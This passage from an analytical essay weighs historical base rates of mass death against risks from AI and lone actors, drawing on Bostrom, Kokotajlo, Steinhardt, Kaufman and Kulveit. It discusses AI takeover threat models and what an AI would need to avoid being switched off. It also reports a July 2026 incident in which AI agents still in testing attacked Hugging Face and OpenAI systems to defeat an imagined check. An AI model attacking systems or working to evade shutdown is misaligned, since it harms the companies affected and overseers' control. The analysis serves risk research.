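On the whole, this history favours the capability explanation. Cortés had the same ambition when he landed as he had two years later, but he couldn't have taken Tenochtitlan without the huge army he had gained by then. Neither he nor Pizarro was a lone agent. Both needed other people's cooperation to succeed, as did Hong Xiuquan in the Taiping Rebellion.

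Kokotajlo answers the charge of cherry-picking by noting that many successful conquerors came from the same small region at about the same time, which can't be a coincidence. A defender of the structural explanation could use this to argue that if Cortés had drowned on the way to Mexico, someone else would probably have conquered it, so the conquest looks structural under the avalanche test. This is a good explanation of why somebody invaded, but unlike the capability explanation, it doesn't explain why the invader needed so many allies.

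The conquests are also better precedents for takeover than for mass killing. Most of the deaths came from disease, which the invaders brought but did not control. Steinhardt's two means of growth were both at work, but separately, since the virus replicated and the armies coordinated.

### What a capable AI system would still lack

Kokotajlo imagines an AI takeover in which people with AI advisers defeat other people, and the advisers gradually become the real rulers. He doesn't expect it to look like a war between humans and robots. An AI system in that position would depend on human allies, as Cortés did, and those allies could refuse to help. It would not be a lone agent until it could manage without them.

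Copies could replace some of these allies, but they need computers to run on. Arbel and colleagues argue that any AI agent with long-term goals will need money, energy and, above all, computing power. They think the law could use this need, since an AI system that can lose its resources has a reason to obey.

The July agents did not securely control any of these. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think some outside process probably ended them, but don't know what it was. The next day Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out of its systems, and the attack wound down. However, OpenAI has said that agents continued to compromise its own systems after that date, so losing access to Hugging Face didn't stop all of them.

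To be safe from being switched off, an AI system would need computers that nobody else controlled. It would also need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, which depend on the work of a very large number of people. In Steinhardt's study of extinctions, predators seldom wiped out their prey, partly because they starved when the prey became rare. Humans were an exception because they could eat something else. An AI system that killed millions of people would likewise risk destroying its own supplies unless it had machines that could do those people's work.

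That would give a well-informed system a strong reason for restraint, but a system can be wrong about what it needs. The July agents attacked a company to defeat a check that didn't exist.

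## Does growing capability make the historical base rate worthless?

By Steinhardt's count, an event that kills a tenth of humanity happens about once every five centuries. That rate comes from a world in which no one acting alone could kill millions of people. If AI or another technology changes this, anyone forecasting the next 25 years has to decide how much weight to give the historical rate.

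### The urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks this is due to luck, not wise policy.

Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thinks secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have made the same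 discovery, and a ban on nuclear physics would have made them wonder about the reason for it. Governments might eventually have confiscated glass and batteries, but by then some people would have hidden supplies. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

A world where the glass-and-battery bomb works and one where it doesn't could have had identical histories up to 1933. A historian in either world would have calculated the same base rate, with the same reasons for trusting it, but it would have been disastrously wrong as a forecast in the world where the bomb works.

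Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Countries can't reliably solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

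### How certain is it that someone would act?

In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe argue that some fraction of people will always choose any given destructive act, whether from hatred, nihilism, revenge, greed or delusion. They conclude that any sufficiently easy means of mass destruction is "virtually certain" to devastate civilisation. Halving this fraction, which they call the "apocalyptic residual", wouldn't halve the risk, they argue, because in many cases one person would be enough.

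Both claims depend on how many attempts we should expect. Suppose that attempts are independent, that each would devastate civilisation, and that there are λ of them per year on average. The chance of at least one in a year is

1 − e^(−λ)

| Expected attempts per year (λ) | Chance of devastation in a year | The same chance with half the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% |
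| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Halving the residual removes half the risk in the bottom row but practically none in the top row, where almost anyone could use the weapon. A pathogen that only specialists could make would belong near the bottom. If 10,000 people could make it and they acted at roughly the airline pilots' rate of one in a million per year, we should expect 0.01 attempts a year. So "virtually certain" is a fair description of the glass-and-battery bomb, but not of every weapon a lone agent could use.

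The residual can also grow or shrink. Ćirković proposes in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create a significant part of it. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel isn't evidence of how often this happens, but experience plausibly makes some people willing to destroy. If so, a propensity measured in one decade may not hold in the next.

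Ćirković also criticises the urn. He points out that luck is hard to prove, and that engineers develop new technologies step by step from existing ones rather than drawing them at random. Researchers could therefore try to map which paths lead to dangerous inventions before anyone takes them. Such a map would be a better guide to a new weapon than the record of mass death, but nobody has made one that covers all of technology.

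### Motives that appear only with the means

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics early, argues that new methods of killing can attract people who would never have used the old ones. He accepts that past terrorist attacks have killed far fewer people than pandemics. But he expects the knowledge, talent and resources needed to cause a catastrophic pandemic to keep falling, and thinks this will change who tries to cause one.

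Terrorists usually want to frighten people for political ends. Kaufman is more worried about someone who believes that animals and the natural world would be better off without humans, or that ending all suffering justifies any harm. This person might want everyone dead and still see no point in killing a thousand people, because that would cause grief without advancing the goal. As long as he has no way to cause extinction, he does nothing and never appears in a database of attacks.

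If Kaufman is right, a forecaster who extrapolates from small attacks to large ones, as Clauset and Woodard did, will miss people who are interested only in large attacks, however well the curve fits. They could also suddenly become more likely to attack once a weapon was powerful enough to interest them.

Nobody can count people who haven't done anything. Kaufman would predict their absence from the record, but they would also be absent if they didn't exist. He thinks the belief that the planet would be better off without humans is uncommon but "not that rare", and offers no number. The known groups with apocalyptic aims were also less patient than his argument requires. RISE plotted to wipe out humanity although it had almost no chance of success, and Aum Shinrikyo carried out much smaller attacks while hoping for an apocalypse. If most people with such aims behaved like this, there should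 be more failed plots on record than there are. Kaufman would answer that the most dangerous ones are capable and careful people who could work in secret for years, and so are the least likely to leave a trace.

### Is there a trend?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He noted that many people in the technology industry claim our world is vulnerable, though Bostrom doesn't. They warn that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of these.

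He later added two quotations in support. One is Kelly's theorem that an individual's power to kill hasn't grown. The other is from Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, nuclear weapons are about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

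Sandberg's comparison fits the capability explanation well. If a dollar buys states and gunmen about the same killing power, states are deadlier mainly because they have more money and staff. A reader of Hanson's post objected that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. The objection matters more for things people can copy. Someone has to manufacture each hydrogen bomb, but a set of instructions or an open-weight AI model costs almost nothing to copy, however much the original cost.

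Hanson's challenge works against the claim that lone attackers have been growing steadily deadlier. It works less well against Bostrom, because the series would stay flat until someone drew a black ball. But anyone who expects a sudden break in a flat series has to say what will cause it. For AI, that means direct evidence of uplift. So far that evidence is weak for novices in a laboratory and much stronger for attacks on computer networks.

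Hanson also worries that unlikely but extreme scenarios may be a poor basis for policy decisions about the future, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Some of these scenarios are arguments for more government and others for less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other.

### What a base rate is for

Steinhardt gives the most careful defence of base rates. He argues that people usually predict disasters by telling stories, most of which are too specific to be probable and include too few causes. Good forecasters start from past cases instead. They can do this even if they think the present differs from the past, because the comparison also helps in "clarifying what's actually new".

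Steinhardt applies this to technology in general. Since no earlier technology has caused a catastrophe by his definition, the novelty of AI alone can't put the risk far above the base rate. Anyone who thinks AI is exceptional has to point to something earlier technologies lacked, and Steinhardt points to its ability to replicate, adapt and coordinate.

This is a sensible procedure, but the clean record of past technologies is weaker evidence than it seems. If 100 major technologies had arrived without a catastrophe, the rule of three would cap the chance of the next one causing a catastrophe at about 3%. That is a loose limit for an event that kills at least 1% of humanity. The clean record also depends on what counts as a cause. Ocean-going ships and guns made the conquest of the Americas possible, and Bostrom suggests that these inventions were a black ball for the people already living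 there. Such deaths fall under war and disease in Steinhardt's categories.

Steinhardt briefly suggests a better test, which is whether catastrophes have kept pace with economic growth rather than with the calendar. If they had, about half of the catastrophes since the year 1 would have happened after 1900, because the world economy has doubled as many times since then as it did in the previous nineteen centuries. But only 16 of the 61 wars and famines on his list did, about a quarter, and a complete list of older events would make that share smaller still. He would like to see a proper analysis, but from these numbers it seems that mass death hasn't kept pace with growth as the world has become richer and more powerful.

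However, nearly all the destructive power the world has gained since 1950 went to armies, governments and large companies. The decline in catastrophes over that period is evidence of how those organisations behave with more power, but not of how individuals would behave with it.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

More powerful technology doesn't only help people who want to kill. In his essay on The Technium, Kelly describes how people make a technology safer as they develop it. They keep explosives away from homes, for example, and he expects them to restrict armed drones in similar ways. He thinks "our society is built" to make it hard for any technology to kill on a massive scale.

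The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument more fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They don't expect much from training AI models to refuse harmful requests, because harm depends on context the model doesn't have. When someone asks for a persuasive email, the model has no information about whether it is for marketing or for stealing passwords. The main defences therefore have to come later, where the attack happens. They include spam filters, browser warnings and staff training against fraudulent emails, and checks on people who buy materials that could be used to make biological weapons.

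AI can improve these defences. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software, so that programmers can fix the flaws before attackers do find and use them. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to measure the balance between offence and defence in each field, not offensive capability alone. They warn that models too restricted to find software flaws would be useless to defenders, while determined attackers could train their own.

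This is a good objection to anyone who looks only at means, but defenders would have a lot to do. If AI made 100 times as many people able to attempt an attack, and they were as likely to try as the people who could before, defenders would have to stop 99 of every 100 otherwise successful attempts to keep the risk the same. That might be possible in computing, where one update can protect millions of machines overnight. Defending against a disease is slower, because health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time. Bostrom thinks there may be no technology that protects against nuclear explosions.

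Defenders might also adopt AI later than attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that hospitals and other safety-critical organisations take up new AI methods decades after their invention, often for good reasons. For example, one widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Attackers don't need a regulator's approval, and they can accept a tool that often fails. They still have to learn to use it, as the novices in the laboratory trial did, but the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring could slow a water company more than someone trying to poison the supply.

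They also expect organisations to test AI systems on minor tasks before trusting them with major ones, and to shut down or redesign any that behave badly. That is probably true of most deployed systems. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so a system can do damage before anyone decides to trust it.

Kaufman agrees that better defences could greatly reduce the risk. He wants laboratories that make custom biological materials to screen orders and customers, and he wants earlier detection of new diseases, better protective equipment and faster vaccines. He and the defenders' side disagree mainly about how much danger will remain. Bostrom and van der Merwe consider the extreme case, in which a weapon is so destructive and easy to make that the police would have to stop everyone who tried to use it.

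### Splitting the rate

None of these arguments changes the causes that produced the old rate. Wars, epidemics and famines can still happen whether or not lone agents become more capable. So it makes sense to keep the historical rate for the old causes and add a separate term for lone agents:

total rate = historical rate + holders × propensity × chance of success

The last factor allows for failed attempts by people who have most of what they need. Steinhardt's rate for events that kill a tenth of humanity, about 820 million people today, is 0.2% a year. Lone agents would add as much again when

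holders = 0.002 / (propensity × chance of success)

| Propensity per year | Every attempt succeeds | 1 in 10 succeeds | 1 in 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 holders | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 200,000 | 2 million | 20 million |

The middle row uses roughly the pilots' propensity. With 2,000 holders, if every attempt succeeded, the total rate would double to 0.4% a year, and the chance of at least one such event in 25 years would rise from about 5% to about 9.5%. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, doubling the rate would take 200,000 holders, slightly more than the 180,000 in Sotos's model of biotechnology. The bottom row allows for the possibility that people are far more reluctant to kill hundreds of millions than to crash a plane.

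The historical rate could be too high by a factor of two, which would halve every number in the table. Lowering the death threshold would raise the numbers. Events that kill 0.1% of humanity have happened about once a decade, 50 times as often as those that kill a tenth. For lone agents to match that rate, 100,000 people would need to have the capability, even if one in a million of them used it each year and none failed. Lone agents could therefore cause most of the very worst events while adding little to mass death in general. Whether they would depends on how often someone able to kill 8 million people could also kill 820 million.

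Righetti estimates a 0.15% chance per year of a lone-wolf epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. If one such epidemic in 100 killed a tenth of humanity, the annual risk would be 0.0015%, about 130 times lower than Steinhardt's rate. Ten million newly capable people would add 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points, between a tenth and a third of Steinhardt's rate. But one in 100 is a guess. If Steinhardt's curve held down to epidemics with 10,000 deaths, only about one in 80,000 would kill a tenth of humanity, and the risk would be negligible. An epidemic designed to spread could easily be worse than the curve implies.

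A single best guess of how many people will have the means can also mislead. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the number will be 100 and a 10% chance that it will be 100,000. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt each year, and every attempt succeeds, the most likely yearly rate is 0.01%, a twentieth of the historical rate. The average across both cases is about 1%, five times the historical rate, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case.

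Narayanan and Kapoor distrust averages of this kind. They call a risk speculative when we don't know whether it is zero but could find out through further research. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers thought in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. They apply the term to AI systems that pursue the wrong aims, but it also fits an easy weapon, because either such a weapon is possible or it isn't. That is a good reason to do the research. But until someone does it, leaving the second term out of the formula treats it as zero, and a historical rate from a time when almost nobody had the means can't justify that.

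### AI also strengthens structures

So far the calculation has changed only the term for lone agents. But AI could also make wars, markets and governments more dangerous, and then the historical rate for those structures would be wrong too.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis covers disasters caused by structures as well as by lone agents. Besides the easy bomb, Bostrom and van der Merwe describe a "safe first strike", a technology that lets a country destroy its rival before the rival can respond. Each country may then attack out of fear of the other, though neither wants a war. Many political scientists believe both superpowers held back during the Cold War partly because, by the mid-1960s, each had weapons that would survive an attack. In another scenario, greenhouse gases warm the planet by 20 degrees, and millions of drivers and electricity users wreck civilisation although each contributes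 almost nothing. People with ordinary motives cause both disasters, so the hypothesis gives no reason to rank lone agents above structures.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could make structures more dangerous without a villain, a war or a sudden jump in ability. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems need human work. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which limits how badly they can treat them. States funded by oil give some idea of what happens when this dependence weakens, because a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them.

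If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that doesn't. Governments face the same pressure from rival states. That makes the danger clearly structural under the avalanche test. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction, but they don't say how likely it is.

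Their most important point for reading the record is that even the worst regimes needed living people. A state that killed or starved too many of its subjects lost workers and soldiers, and a murderous ideology needed enough living believers to spread it. These limits have applied to every war and famine on Steinhardt's list. If AI removes them, the past death tolls of structures are as poor a guide to the future as those of lone killers, because both depended on means that are now changing.

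Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the society they describe slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People interpret events and respond to them, sometimes in advance. In his example, a sound bank fails because its customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Fear of AI could likewise produce mass movements, new laws or sudden reversals long before machines took over the economy.

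Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that companies made rich by AI would use their wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might otherwise restrain them. It is hard to say who is right, because their case rests on incentives and Jedlička's on historical analogies that he calls mainly heuristic. Even if people did resist, they wouldn't necessarily be safer. Jedlička expects that the spread of AI could bring major social conflict.

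In the formula, the symmetry objection means multiplying the historical rate by some factor k. If AI tripled the danger from structures, it would take 6,000 holders instead of 2,000 for the danger from lone agents to match it. If AI made famines and wars rarer, it would take fewer than 2,000. Nobody has measured k any better than the number of holders. The capability explanation is therefore a reason not to rank structural risk first just because structures caused the mass deaths in the record, but it isn't a reason to rank that risk last.

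Narayanan and Kapoor put structures first for another reason. They expect inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power to matter far more than catastrophic misuse or misalignment, because people and organisations already have the motives and AI only has to amplify them. They base this on how earlier technologies, such as those of the Industrial Revolution, disrupted societies, and they think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. AI may change more for individuals than for states, which have long had the means to kill millions. Even so, the risk from states could grow by a larger amount, because it is much larger to begin with.

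The two dangers also affect each other. Bostrom and van der Merwe consider protecting the world from an easy bomb with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that sends sound and video to computers that check for suspicious behaviour. They don't recommend building it, and they acknowledge that it could protect a despotic regime from rebellion. It would also give a government the kind of security apparatus that Kulveit and colleagues fear, one able to stop a protest before it starts. If Ćirković is right that totalitarian rule creates people who want to destroy the world, a despot who took over the system would create more of the people it was meant to catch.
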